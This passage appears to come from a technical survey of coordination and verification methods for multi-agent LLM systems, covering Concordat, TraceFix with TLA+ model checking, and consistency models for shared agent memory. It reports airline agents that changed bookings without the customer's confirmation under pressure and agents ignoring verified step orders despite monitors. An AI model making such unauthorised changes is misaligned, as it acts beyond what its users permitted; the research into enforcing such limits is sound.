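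Such choices are easy to get wrong. While formalising them, Qin and colleagues discovered that the rules sketched in Montesi's own textbook, *Introduction to Choreographies*, allowed deadlocks. Their corrected rules assume synchronous communication, in which a sender waits until the recipient takes the message, so the proof does not extend to ZipperGen's queues. The theory also concerns distributed programs in general, and it is supported by mathematical proof, not experiments.

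### Agents with interests of their own

These guarantees all assume that each participant runs the program it is given. In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) ask why an agent would do so when it represents someone whose interests conflict with those of the other participants. Their example is a choreography for buying a book. The buyer sends a title, the seller names a price, and if the price is within the buyer's budget, they exchange the book for money. In the projected programs, the seller sends the book first and then waits for payment. A buyer who keeps the book without paying has departed from the protocol, so the proof of deadlock-freedom doesn't protect the seller.

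Pact extends choreographies with three constructs. The first marks decisions that an agent makes strategically, such as a seller's price. The second declares what an agent values, such as a book's quality, but not how much the agent values it, because a sensible negotiator would not reveal that honestly. The third marks facts that no participant controls, and each agent supplies its own estimate of their probabilities. With these additions, a protocol corresponds to a formal game, and an agent can calculate whether taking part is worthwhile.

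Suppose a good book is worth $20 to the buyer, a bad one is worth $4, and half of all books are good. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most $12, the average value of a book. Paying $18 would make sense only if that price proved the book was good, but the seller of a bad book can charge $18 too. Economists call this the market for lemons.

Pact's solver reproduces parts of it by letting a simulated buyer and seller reason about each other to a limited depth. At depth 0, the buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller learns to charge a high price for any book. At greater depths, the buyer still treats the price as a signal but relies on it less.

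This analysis covers incentives, which the other methods ignore, but it is still at an early stage. The lemons calculation uses simulated reasoners rather than language models, and real agents may not choose as the solver predicts. Gopinathan and colleagues still have to define Pact's semantics formally and prove that the translation from protocol to game is correct.

### Withholding tools from a single agent

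*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies the idea of session types to an agent that chooses its own tool calls. A Concordat protocol is a finite-state machine P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state, F the set of final states, and δ gives the possible next states for each action. In every turn, the language model receives only the tools the current state permits. For example, a refund agent doesn't receive the tool for proposing a refund until it has verified the customer's identity, and only a person can approve the proposal. If the model calls a tool it wasn't given, the program rejects the call before it has any effect.

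When a developer defines an agent, Concordat checks that every state is reachable and that a final state can be reached from each one. This rules out dead ends but, like deadlock-freedom in ZipperGen, doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish. Concordat also checks agents derived from existing ones. It erases the new agent's extra actions and determines whether the original protocol permits the remaining sequence. For example, if a developer adds an "instant refund" tool that bypasses identity checks and approval, Concordat rejects the new agent.

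Sikaroudi tested the method on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The simulated customers were told to answer the first request for confirmation with resistance, such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only when asked again. The standard agent had the rule in its prompt, while Concordat withheld all tools that change bookings unless the customer's latest message contained "yes" or a variant of it.

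| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

When customers were cooperative, Haiku followed the rule in all 50 tasks without enforcement, so a test without pressure would not have revealed the problem. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the benchmark still gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the bookings ended up as expected.

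The zeros are less impressive than they look, since the measurement and the enforcement used the same test for "yes". The standard agent's violations and the small effect on task success are more informative. Haiku passed seven fewer runs with Concordat, which could easily be chance, though a larger study might confirm the difference. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had handed the customer over to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then told the agent to explain the rule and ask again, and used this version with GPT-4.1. Because the model and the instructions changed together, the comparison can't show how much the new instructions helped.

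The protocol also checks less than the policy requires. A customer's reply of "Yes, but not that one" would unlock the tools, and a single "yes" permits any number of changes until the customer's next message, whether or not they match what the agent described. A confirmation button tied to one specific change would fix both problems. Concordat so far governs each agent's session separately. Sikaroudi lists projection from a shared protocol for several agents as future work.

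## TraceFix and the model checking of coordination protocols

ZipperGen rules out deadlocks by restricting what a designer can write, and its workflow language has no construct for locks. Some teams need locks, for example when several agents share one build server. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model write the coordination protocol freely and then uses a model checker to search it for errors. For each error, the checker returns a counterexample, which the language model uses to repair the protocol. Once the checker finds no more errors, the protocol becomes part of the agents' prompts.

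### TLA+, PlusCal and TLC

TraceFix relies on TLA+, a language for describing transition systems. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Lamport, who designed the language, explains that the main parts of a description are an initial condition, which defines the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which defines the possible steps.

These two parts determine only what may happen, so a system that never moves also fits the description. To require progress, the modeller adds a fairness condition, such as "a process that stays able to take its next step eventually takes it". Lamport notes that engineers often leave fairness out, because errors in which a system does something wrong are more common and harder to find than errors in which it fails to act. TLA+ can't express a claim such as "99% of runs end correctly", because its properties must hold in every run.

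Most engineers start with PlusCal, which looks like a simple programming language and which a translator turns into TLA+. Lamport (2017), in *A PlusCal User's Manual*, describes the features that matter most for coordination:

- A label marks the start of a step. Everything between one label and the next happens at once, so no other process can act in between.
- "await" makes a process wait until a condition is true.
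- "either … or …" is a nondeterministic choice between branches.
- The variable "pc", short for program counter, records the label that each process has reached.

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, finds all states one step from the starting states, then all states two steps away, and so on until no new ones appear. Because of this order, the first counterexample it finds is usually one of the shortest.

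### Two agents and two locks

A lock is a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. In one of the faulty protocols that TraceFix repaired, a developer and a runner (an agent that builds and tests each change) both needed the repository and the build server, but took the two locks in opposite order. A simplified version in PlusCal is:

```
process (Developer = "developer") {
  d1: await repo = "free";    repo := "developer";
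  d2: await server = "free";  server := "developer";
  d3: repo := "free";         server := "free"; }

process (Runner = "runner") {
  r1: await server = "free";  server := "runner";
  r2: await repo = "free";    repo := "runner";
  r3: server := "free";       repo := "free"; }
```

Each process has four positions, its three labels and "done", which gives 16 combinations. In three of them both agents would hold the same lock, so only 13 states are reachable. One of these is a deadlock, and TLC reaches it in two steps:

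| Step | Event | Repository | Server | Next labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Free | Free | d1, r1 |
| 1 | Developer takes the repository | Developer | Free | d2, r1 |
| 2 | Runner takes the server | Developer | Runner | d2, r2 |

The developer now waits for the server while the runner waits for the repository, a situation called a circular wait. A test can easily miss this error because everything works if the developer takes both locks before the runner starts.

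The standard repair is a fixed lock order. If the runner also takes the repository first, it can't hold the server while the developer holds the repository. The repaired protocol has 12 reachable states, and the only state without a next step is the one where both processes are done.

Acquiring locks in a fixed order prevents circular waits for any number of agents and locks. The designer numbers the locks, and an agent may request only a lock with a higher number than any it already holds. In a circular wait, each agent waits for a lock held by the next agent, which is itself waiting for a higher-numbered lock. The numbers would have to rise all the way around the circle and return to the first one, which is impossible.

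TraceFix repaired the actual protocol differently. The developer no longer takes the server, and the runner no longer takes the repository, so neither holds one lock while waiting for the other. This also prevents a circular wait, but it works only for tasks that never need both resources at once.

Other systems look for deadlocks while the agents are running. *SyncPlan* (2026) draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for, searches for a cycle at every time step, and replans if it finds one. Databases often break a deadlock by cancelling one participant and undoing its changes. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that this fails when an agent's changes have already taken effect in the outside world, because the system can't undo them.

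### From a task description to running agents

TraceFix has six stages:

1. **Topology.** A language model reads the task description and writes a topology 𝒯 = (A, R, C), which lists the agents A, the shared resources R and the message channels C. A resource is a lock or a counter, such as a stock of eight biological samples. Each channel delivers messages in order and permits only certain labels. In a drug-discovery task, for example, the regulatory specialist can send the project director only "approval" or "conditional approval".
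2. **Process code.** The model writes one PlusCal process for each agent. Where an agent will have to make a decision, such as approving a text or requesting changes, the code uses "either … or …", so TLC checks both outcomes.
3. **Check.** TLC searches every order of steps and every choice, with a limit on the length of each message queue.
4. **Repair.** If TLC finds an error, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the process code. It leaves the topology unchanged.
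5. **Prompts.** TraceFix copies each verified process word for word into the agent's prompt, along with the channels and locks the agent may use.
6. **Monitor.** While the agents work, a program rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't permit.

TLC checks four main properties: the agents can't deadlock, no two agents hold the same lock, no agent finishes while still holding a lock, and no message remains unread when all agents have finished.

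The queue limit is normally three messages per channel. Xia and colleagues say that a run exceeding it counts as an error. If so, a successful check also covers unlimited queues, because no run exceeds the limit. However, they report that lowering the limit helped when a check took too long. Under the stated rule, a lower limit would either produce an error or leave the search unchanged, so in those cases the limit may have cut off part of the search.

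A separate test with limits of 3, 5 and 7 doesn't settle the matter. Four of the five hard tasks with the most channels passed at every limit. The fifth timed out after 300 seconds at all three, although a protocol for the same task had passed the main check in under a minute. The main check may have used a lower limit or a simpler protocol.

### Seven agents writing a survey paper

The largest search in the benchmark concerned a team of seven agents with six locks and 17 channels. Four researchers each write a section of a survey paper, a data analyst prepares their figures, a reviewer accepts sections or returns them, and an editor-in-chief assembles the paper. TLC found a deadlock in the first version and returned a trace of 97 steps, which comes down to four events:

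1. The analyst answers one request for figures from each researcher and then finishes.
2. The reviewer sends the fourth researcher's section back for revision.
3. That researcher asks the analyst for new figures and waits for a reply that will never come.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's final approval.

A test where the reviewer accepted every section on first reading would not have revealed this deadlock. In the repaired version, the analyst accepts requests in any order and records which researchers are done, instead of stopping after a fixed number of requests. The reviewer had a similar fault because it counted approvals, and a second repair replaced the count with a record for each researcher. TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding an error.

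### Results at design time

The benchmark has 48 tasks, with an easy, a medium and a hard version of each of 16 scenarios. The scenarios include software development, medical consultation, semiconductor manufacturing and the dining philosophers, a classic deadlock puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the protocols. All 48 passed TLC, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. The first attempt succeeded for 14 of the 16 easy tasks, 12 of the medium and 4 of the hard.

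Locks alone caused no trouble, since all nine tasks without channels passed immediately. The errors came mostly from messages combined with retries or branches. Of the 29 repairs, 20 addressed deadlocks. In seven of these, an agent committed to reading one channel before it was clear which channel would have a message. In six, a coordinating agent finished too early, like the data analyst. Another five repairs followed checks that took too long, three corrected syntax errors, and one dealt with unread messages.

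Every final check took less than 60 seconds, and the median was under one second. The number of states ranged from 30 to 7.7 million. Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time doesn't depend on the number of states, but their three slowest checks, which took 45 to 57 seconds, all came from the five tasks with more than two million states.

State explosion also occurs in the tasks that use only locks. The shared-codebase task has 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven, so each added agent multiplies the number by about eight. At that rate, nine agents would produce more than 130 million. Dantas and colleagues report that checking concurrent agents is PSPACE-complete in general, so every known method can take exponential time. The two multi-agent studies in their survey avoided this problem by treating the whole system as a single thread, whereas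 TLC covers the interleavings of the agents' steps.

Designing and verifying a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 per task on average. This only has to be done once, because the agents can reuse the protocol in every later run.

### Results with running agents

To find out how much the protocols help in practice, the researchers ran simulations of all 48 tasks with four ways of coordinating the agents:

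- **Topology-monitored:** the agents have the verified protocol in their prompts, and the monitor rejects operations outside the topology.
- **Mediator-enforced:** a central program carries out all lock and channel operations for the agents, so they can't break the coordination rules.
- **Prompt-only:** the agents have the same tools and protocol-based prompts, but no program checks their operations against the topology.
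- **Chat-only:** the agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.

The agents used GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano. Each task ran three times with no injected failures, three times with one and three times with two, which makes 48 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 runs in total. The main results cover the 432 runs of each method with GPT-5-mini:

| Measure | Topology-monitored | Prompt-only | Mediator-enforced | Chat-only |
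|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives met, average | 89.4% | 86.2% | 78.4% | 75.0% |
| Runs that met all objectives | 81.5% | 69.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
| Runs with deadlock or livelock | 8.8% | 21.1% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| Tool calls that hit a resource conflict | 3.2% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 61.2% |

A livelock is a run in which agents keep acting without making progress. The comparison between the topology-monitored and prompt-only agents is the most informative, because they had the same protocol and differed only in the monitor. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run, and the monitored agents deadlocked or livelocked less than half as often as the prompt-only agents. The mediator prevented even more deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, so many of its runs left the last few objectives unfinished.

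With the weaker GPT-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with the other two methods. Xia and colleagues conclude that a verified protocol protects against a smaller model's weaknesses, but enforcement is the more likely explanation for the smaller drops, because the prompt-only agents had the verified protocol too.

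A topology-monitored run took 93 seconds and cost $0.19 on average. A single agent that did all the work in sequence took 304 seconds but cost $0.10. The comparison does not include the single agent's success rate.

### The effect of verification alone

The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because no group of agents used an unverified version of the same protocol. The researchers tested that effect in a paired ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran each of 15 tasks with a protocol that had passed TLC and with one that had failed, always under the topology monitor. Deadlocks or livelocks occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed protocols (42 of 135) and 14.1% of runs with the verified ones (19 of 135). Average completion was 72.6% with the failed protocols and 82.1% with the verified ones.

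The 14.1% in the ablation and the 8.8% in the main comparison are both rates for verified protocols under the same monitor. The ablation's rate is probably higher because it used only tasks in which TLC had found errors, and these tend to be hard.

The 270 runs cover only 15 tasks, with 18 runs each, so the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The benefit was largest when tools failed and for tasks whose original protocol had a deadlock. Results were mixed for tasks whose original check had run out of time. The paper's detailed example is the software task with the circular wait between developer and runner. Neither version of that protocol deadlocked in any of its nine runs, but with two injected failures, the protocol that had failed the check met 70.8% of objectives, compared with 100% for the verified one.

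### Why verified protocols still deadlock

TLC proves that agents can't deadlock as long as they follow the protocol, but the order of the steps is only an instruction in the prompt, which a language model may ignore. The monitor enforces only which channels, labels and locks each agent may use. If ℰ is the set of permitted operations, the monitor accepts every sequence in ℰ*, meaning any of these operations in any order, while the verified protocol allows far fewer sequences.

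Suppose the prompts tell the developer and the runner to take the repository first, but the runner notices that the server is idle and takes it right away. The monitor allows this because the runner may use both locks. If the developer already holds the repository and next requests the server, the agents are back in the original deadlock. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies because the running agents don't conform to the model.

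Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% of deadlocks and livelocks to such departures from the step order. Some of these runs could have followed the protocol and still livelocked, because TLC doesn't check for livelock.

Studies of single agents have also found that a rule in a prompt is less reliable than a rule in code. Sikaroudi's airline agents broke a confirmation rule under pressure when it was only in the prompt. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a plan for each airline request and verified the plan against the airline's policy before the agent acted. In 50 tasks, verification reduced policy violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. A monitor that checked every tool call before it ran reduced both counts to zero. This follows from the design, since the monitor applied the same rules that the researchers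 used to count violations. But the agents also completed at least as many tasks as before.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares several degrees of control over an LLM agent in simulated procurement projects, where some steps depend on others and the user cancels or repeats steps. When Qwen3-235B answered without step-by-step reasoning and had only the conversation to go on, it completed 38% of projects without error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, direct instructions in each turn to 84%, and a program that also refused invalid actions to 98%. With step-by-step reasoning, the last two methods no longer differed significantly.

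Enforcement can also produce worse results than conversation alone, as it did for a smaller model in a test where the program had to judge from free text whether an action was due. Locks and channels avoid this problem because a program can determine exactly who holds a lock.

### Enforcing the order of steps

Xia and colleagues propose adding a program counter for each agent to the monitor, but have not tested this. The monitor would track the label each agent has reached in its verified process and accept only the lock and channel operations that come next. Every run would then be the beginning of a run that TLC has checked, so a deadlock like the one above couldn't occur. An agent could still leave the others waiting by doing nothing, because the monitor can't force an agent to perform an operation.

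A program counter would take away some of the agents' freedom to improvise. Suppose the build server breaks down while the developer holds the repository. Under the present monitor, the developer can release the repository early. With a program counter, it could do this only if the verified process has a branch for a broken server. Otherwise it would have to keep the lock while the other agents wait. The mediator's low completion rate suggests that this restriction could lower completion. It doesn't measure the effect of a program counter, though, because the mediator also took the operations away from the agents.

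A designer can restore some freedom by adding a branch for each foreseeable failure. But every branch enlarges the search, and TLC already took too long to check some hard protocols.

Another option is to enforce particular rules and leave the rest of the order open, as Soteria's monitor does by default. For example, a monitor could refuse any lock request that breaks the fixed lock order. This would prevent circular waits over locks and would reduce the agents' autonomy only slightly. It would not prevent deadlocks over messages, which were the main problem in the benchmark.

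### What TLC does not check

TraceFix checks only safety properties, so a verified protocol may never finish. Xia and colleagues deliberately left out liveness because a reviewer may have good reason to reject a text repeatedly, and a protocol that allows this would fail a check that every run ends. TLC could check that all agents finish under a fairness assumption about the reviewer.

TLC also does not check whether the agents do the task well, or at all. A protocol satisfies all four properties if every agent finishes immediately, so a repair can remove steps that the task needs and still pass. Xia and colleagues report a milder form of this problem, which they call semantic drift. When TLC ran out of time, some repairs simplified retries and branches until the protocol no longer fully matched the task.

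The topology may also be wrong. Before TLC runs, a program checks that the topology is well formed, for instance that every channel connects declared agents. If the topology has no lock for a file that two agents edit, TLC can't detect that they might overwrite each other's changes, and repairs won't add the lock because they leave the topology unchanged. The benchmark hardly tested this risk, since its task descriptions already named the agents, resources and channels.

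Some tasks need no locks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can give each agent its own copy of a repository, so the agents don't compete for files, though they must still combine their changes later. The researchers recommend locks and channels only where copying is impossible, as with a laboratory instrument, and where the order of work isn't known in advance.

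## Consistency models for memory that agents share

Databases have long had ways to prevent the overwrites that TraceFix misses when its topology lacks a lock for a shared file. A program groups its reads and writes into a transaction, and the database runs many transactions at once while limiting how they affect one another. The usual standard for correctness is serializability, which means the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Weaker guarantees let the database run faster but permit certain errors, called anomalies. A consistency model defines which histories of reads and writes a system may produce.

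### A transaction with a model call in the middle

An agent's work on shared data resembles a transaction with a long pause. The harness reads the data into the context, the language model generates text for seconds or minutes, and the harness writes the result. Other agents can change the data in the meantime, but the context still holds the old version.

Suppose the plan for the password-reset page lists two tasks, "form" and "email", and two agents each want to add a third:

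| Time | Event | Plan in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Coder reads version 1 | form, email |
| 5 s | Reviewer reads version 1 | form, email |
| 25 s | Reviewer saves version 2 | form, email, phone test |
| 40 s | Coder saves version 3 | form, email, login limit |

The phone test has disappeared. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the plan would contain both new tasks, so this run is not serializable. Database researchers call the error a lost update.

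One remedy is a lock that the coder takes before reading the plan and holds until it has saved its change. The reviewer would then have to wait 35 seconds, until the coder saves at 40 seconds. Another remedy is optimistic concurrency control, in which the store accepts a write only if the plan is still at the version the agent read. The store would reject the coder's change at 40 seconds, and the coder would have to read version 2 and generate its change again.

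Optimistic control works well when conflicts are rare, and they become more likely the longer a generation takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other agents change the plan at random moments, once every 300 seconds on average. The chance of at least one change within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/300). This is about 1 in 30,000 for a database transaction of 0.01 seconds, 12.5% for a generation of 40 seconds, and over 99.999% for an agent that works for an hour. Such an agent would almost never pass the check, and if it held a lock for the hour instead, it would block the other agents. *CoAgent* concludes that both optimistic control and locking fall short for agents that run for hours or days, and that giving each agent its own copy and merging the copies at the end provides only weak isolation.

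Lost updates are easy to produce with current software. In all 20 trials of a test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and overwrote data without an error message. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) had four agents append steps to a shared plan on Letta, a server that gives agents lasting memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 steps disappeared, the number expected if only one write survived each round. Khan also reproduced a fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which a later step erased a to-do list at the end of a run by overwriting it with an empty value.

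### Four anomalies

Khan models shared memory as a set of cells with values, plus a registry of available tools. Each operation has read, generation and write phases. Its record contains the read and write times, the values read and written, and the tools available at each time. A history is a sequence of these records.

| Anomaly | Example trace | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Flight agent reads "14 June"; another agent changes the date to "21 June"; flight agent books 14 June | Stale read, or lost update if the agent overwrites the cell it read |
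| Phantom tool | Agent reads the registry and plans to call "book"; an administrator removes "book"; agent calls it anyway | Phantom read, in which the rows that match a query change during a transaction |
| Causal cascade | Planner writes a plan; executor acts on it and saves a result; supervisor retracts the plan; the result remains | Missing cascading abort, the rule that cancelling a transaction also cancels those that used its data |
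| Tool-effect reordering | Agent requests "create database", then "enable live traffic"; the traffic starts first | Non-atomic commit, in which parts of a distributed transaction take effect separately |

Stale generation has the most precise timing condition. It occurs when an operation i reads a cell, an operation j by another agent writes a different value to that cell, and their read times r and write times w satisfy

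rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ.

The lost plan update meets this condition, since 0 < 25 < 40. The definition also covers the case where a date changes from 14 June to 21 June and back before the flight agent books, even though the booking is then correct.

These anomalies define five levels of consistency. Level 0 permits all four, and each higher level excludes one more: stale generation at level 1, causal cascades at level 2, tool-effect reordering at level 3, and phantom tools at level 4. The order is a practical choice, since the anomalies could be excluded one at a time in 24 different orders. Khan calls this structure mathematically trivial and bases the paper's claim to novelty on its machine-checked proofs.

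### What the model checker and the proofs cover

Khan described the operations in TLA+ and used the TLC model checker to search for anomalies with at most two agents, two cells and four operations. TLC found traces that exhibit them. The same traces are possible in larger systems because the additional agents can remain idle. However, finding no anomalies in a small system would not rule them out in a larger one.

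Consistent snapshots, which give an agent the values as they were at a single moment, are not enough to prevent stale generation. The model checker TLC found a five-state trace in which every agent reads a correct snapshot and stale generation still occurs, because the data changes between the snapshot and the write. Preventing this anomaly also requires a rule about what happens during generation.

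The proofs use Verus, a tool that checks mathematical statements about programs written in Rust. They comprise 274 separate statements and cover three kinds of program:

- **Detectors.** For three of the anomalies, the detector reports a recorded history exactly when it meets the definition. The detector for causal cascades can also raise false alarms.
- **Level 1 runtimes.** A runtime is the program that carries out the agents' reads and writes. Locking and serializable snapshot isolation, a strict form of optimistic control, always prevent stale generation. Ordinary snapshot isolation does so only if every operation writes something.
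- **Higher levels.** Separate small programs prevent the other anomalies, but they are not part of the runtimes in the main evaluation.

The proofs assume that Rust's standard lock works as specified, and they make two assumptions about how the programs encode names and empty values.

To classify a real run, a wrapper around the agents records each operation and passes the records to the detectors. A run with stale generation gets level 0, whatever else happened in it, and a run with no anomalies gets level 4. The level applies to that run, not to the system that produced it.

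The detector for causal cascades needs a record of which operations the system cancelled, but ordinary logs often omit this. It therefore reports any value that an agent read but no recorded operation wrote, including harmless starting values unless the log records them as writes.

Missing reads are harder to deal with. A language model may rely on a plan that entered its context several steps earlier, which the record of the current operation may omit. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose recording everything an agent observes through its inputs and tool calls. These observations and the agent's writes form the task's footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes.

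### How prevention works

Khan's locking runtime reserves cells before an agent reads them and rejects other operations on those cells until the agent has written. The snapshot runtime lets all agents read at once, then checks before each write whether the cells that the agent read have changed, and aborts the operation if they have.

The snapshot runtime skips this check when an operation writes nothing. An agent can therefore read an outdated ticket, write nothing to shared memory and pass its decision on in a message. Database researchers know this problem well. The serializable version prevents it by checking read-only operations too.

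To prevent causal cascades, the runtime records which earlier operations each operation depends on, directly or indirectly. If a supervisor retracts a plan, the runtime also cancels every result based on it. To handle phantom tools, the runtime checks before the call that the tool still exists and that its description hasn't changed. The agent could instead keep using the description it saved when it read the registry, but the call would still fail if the tool relied on an outside service that its owner had shut down.

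To prevent tool effects from being reordered, a sequencer holds back each effect until all earlier ones are complete. If three calls finish after 5, 2 and 4 seconds, the sequencer releases all three effects at 5 seconds, in the order of the requests. This works only for effects that the system can hold back. An email takes effect when the tool sends it, so the harness must run such calls one after another.

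Khan tested the problem in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework that runs the tool calls from one turn concurrently. GPT-4o-mini received a task with five dependent steps, from creating a database to enabling live traffic. It requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time, and its steps never took effect out of order. The conversation log always listed results in the order requested, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the error. Running the calls in sequence fixed the problem. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

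### How often the anomalies occur and what prevention costs

The main evaluation ran GPT-4o on three kinds of work. In "edit and review", two agents read the same document and then both write to it. In "plan and execute", they work in sequence. In "triage", three agents handle a ticket one after another, with overlapping reads. The table gives the share of 100 sessions with stale generation:

| Runtime | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Triage |
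|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The 100% follows from the design of the task, and the 3% comes from read-only operations that skipped the check. In "edit and review", both methods got zeros because they kept the data consistent by discarding the reviewer's write, which was half of the work, in every session.

Sessions with snapshot isolation cost about the same as sessions without concurrency control, but the runtime discards aborted work without repeating it, so this comparison leaves out the cost of second attempts. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, agents did generate again after each abort. The percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the abort rate, so agents use about 54% more tokens if half of all attempts abort. Locking raised the cost of triage by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude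 Sonnet 4.5, but changed costs little in the other two tasks.

Khan's summary gives an overhead of about 8% for snapshot isolation on one task. The test aborted 5% of writes at random rather than in response to real conflicts, so the figure depends on the chosen abort rate.

The frequency of stale generation depends on whether agents share data they can change. Khan found none in 500 sessions modelled on public example programs without such data, but 90 cases in 100 sessions with a shared workspace. The detector also found none in 600 of the traces that Cemri and colleagues collected for MAST. Few of those traces contained the pattern of reads and writes that the anomaly requires, so the result is weak evidence about systems built around shared memory. The program could not convert the formats of the other 642 traces in the public collection.

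Another way to prevent conflicts is to let tasks run in parallel unless their footprints overlap. Mraz and colleagues tested this by having agents remove an outdated option from Django, a web framework. A plan that respected the order of tasks but ignored their use of data took about 40% less time than sequential work, but it produced errors. In one type of error, two agents edited the same test file and one version replaced the other. The tests can still pass afterward because the lost version's checks are gone. After seeing which dependencies it had missed, the planner wrote a corrected plan that succeeded and ran 1.23 times as fast as sequential work. A first attempt wouldn't have this information, because an agent's footprint emerges only as it works.

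### Replayed outputs and fresh ones

Kahn's theory treats each output as a fixed function of what the agent read, but a language model's output can vary for the same input even at temperature zero. Durable-execution engines, which resume long-running programs after a crash, achieve this determinism in a limited sense by logging every model output and tool response. After a crash, the engine restarts the program and supplies the logged results instead of calling the model and tools again. If the server fails just after the flight agent has chosen a flight, the restarted agent receives the same choice from the log. Only the steps after the last logged result make new calls to the model.

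Replay makes one run repeatable, but two separate runs can still differ. It also reuses the results of old reads, so if the trip date changes while the server is down, the restarted agent still has 14 June in its context. The system must therefore check the current trip date before it books.

The proofs remain valid when a model generates its outputs afresh, because they allow an operation to write any value. The check before a write also works for any output. But a detected anomaly is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the data changed during generation, and the agent might have written the same thing with the new data.

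To measure how often a stale read matters, Khan gave agents the same context with either the old or the new value. In a controlled task where agents assigned priorities to tickets, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In cases from the recorded sessions, where the agent had originally read a cell before anyone had filled it, the effect depended on the agent's role. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. The editor's didn't change because it wrote its text without relying on what it had read. A system that aborts on every detected conflict would therefore discard much of the editor's work for no benefit. Each retry also produces a new output, which may be worse than the discarded one.

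### Compensating actions

Aborting an operation does not undo an action that has already taken effect outside the shared memory. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) handles such actions with sagas, a database technique from 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into steps T₁, …, Tₙ that take effect immediately, and pairs each with a compensating action C₁, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁ in that order.

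In one example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The steps are the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the agents cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight. A graph records which bookings depend on which, so the agents can replan only the affected part of the trip.

Sagas provide weaker isolation than database transactions because other agents can see each booking before the whole trip succeeds. Suppose a budget agent refuses a museum ticket because the flight has used up the money, and the flight is then cancelled. The reason for the refusal is gone, but cancelling the bookings does not reverse it unless the dependency graph includes the refusal. Khan classifies this design as preventing causal cascades but not stale generation, since an agent can still book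 a date that has just changed.

A compensating action may also fail to restore the original state. If agents cancel a flight, the airline may charge a fee, and the seat may be gone when they want it back. Mraz and colleagues point out that other people can see a software deployment as soon as it happens, so a later rollback can't reverse what they did with it. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment but doesn't make up for the time the payer went without it. No compensating action can make a recipient forget an email or a disclosed password.

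Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services treat agents' actions as tentative until the agents confirm them. The travel agents would then reserve all five items and confirm them only after every reservation had succeeded. If a service doesn't offer this option, a designer can put irreversible steps last or require a person to approve them.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave scheduling problems to four language models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. They compared individual plans without measuring success rates, and they did not test bookings or cancellations. In one problem, a traffic accident near Boston's airport at 1 p.m. required a new plan. DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent such mistakes. Research on this kind of recovery is comparatively scarce. *Always-On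 Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving agents' data than to recovering it.

### Contradictions without conflicting access

All these methods look for agents that access the same data, but agents can also contradict each other in separate records. Mraz and colleagues describe a case in which one agent finds no use of a definition in a program and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it in a different file. The two changes merge without a conflict, but the program now refers to a deleted definition. This resembles write skew, a database anomaly in which two transactions read overlapping data and then write to different places. A system that tracks reads can still detect the problem, because each agent changed something that the other had relied on. The system must record the search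 for uses of the definition as well as the files that the agents opened.

Tracking reads doesn't catch a contradiction between two agents if neither read the other's data. Suppose one agent writes in the security policy that password-reset links expire after 15 minutes, while another writes on the help page that they last 24 hours. Neither has read the other's page, so the two operations have no data in common. The result is the same in either order, so the run is serializable. It also passes level 4, because none of the four anomalies has occurred.

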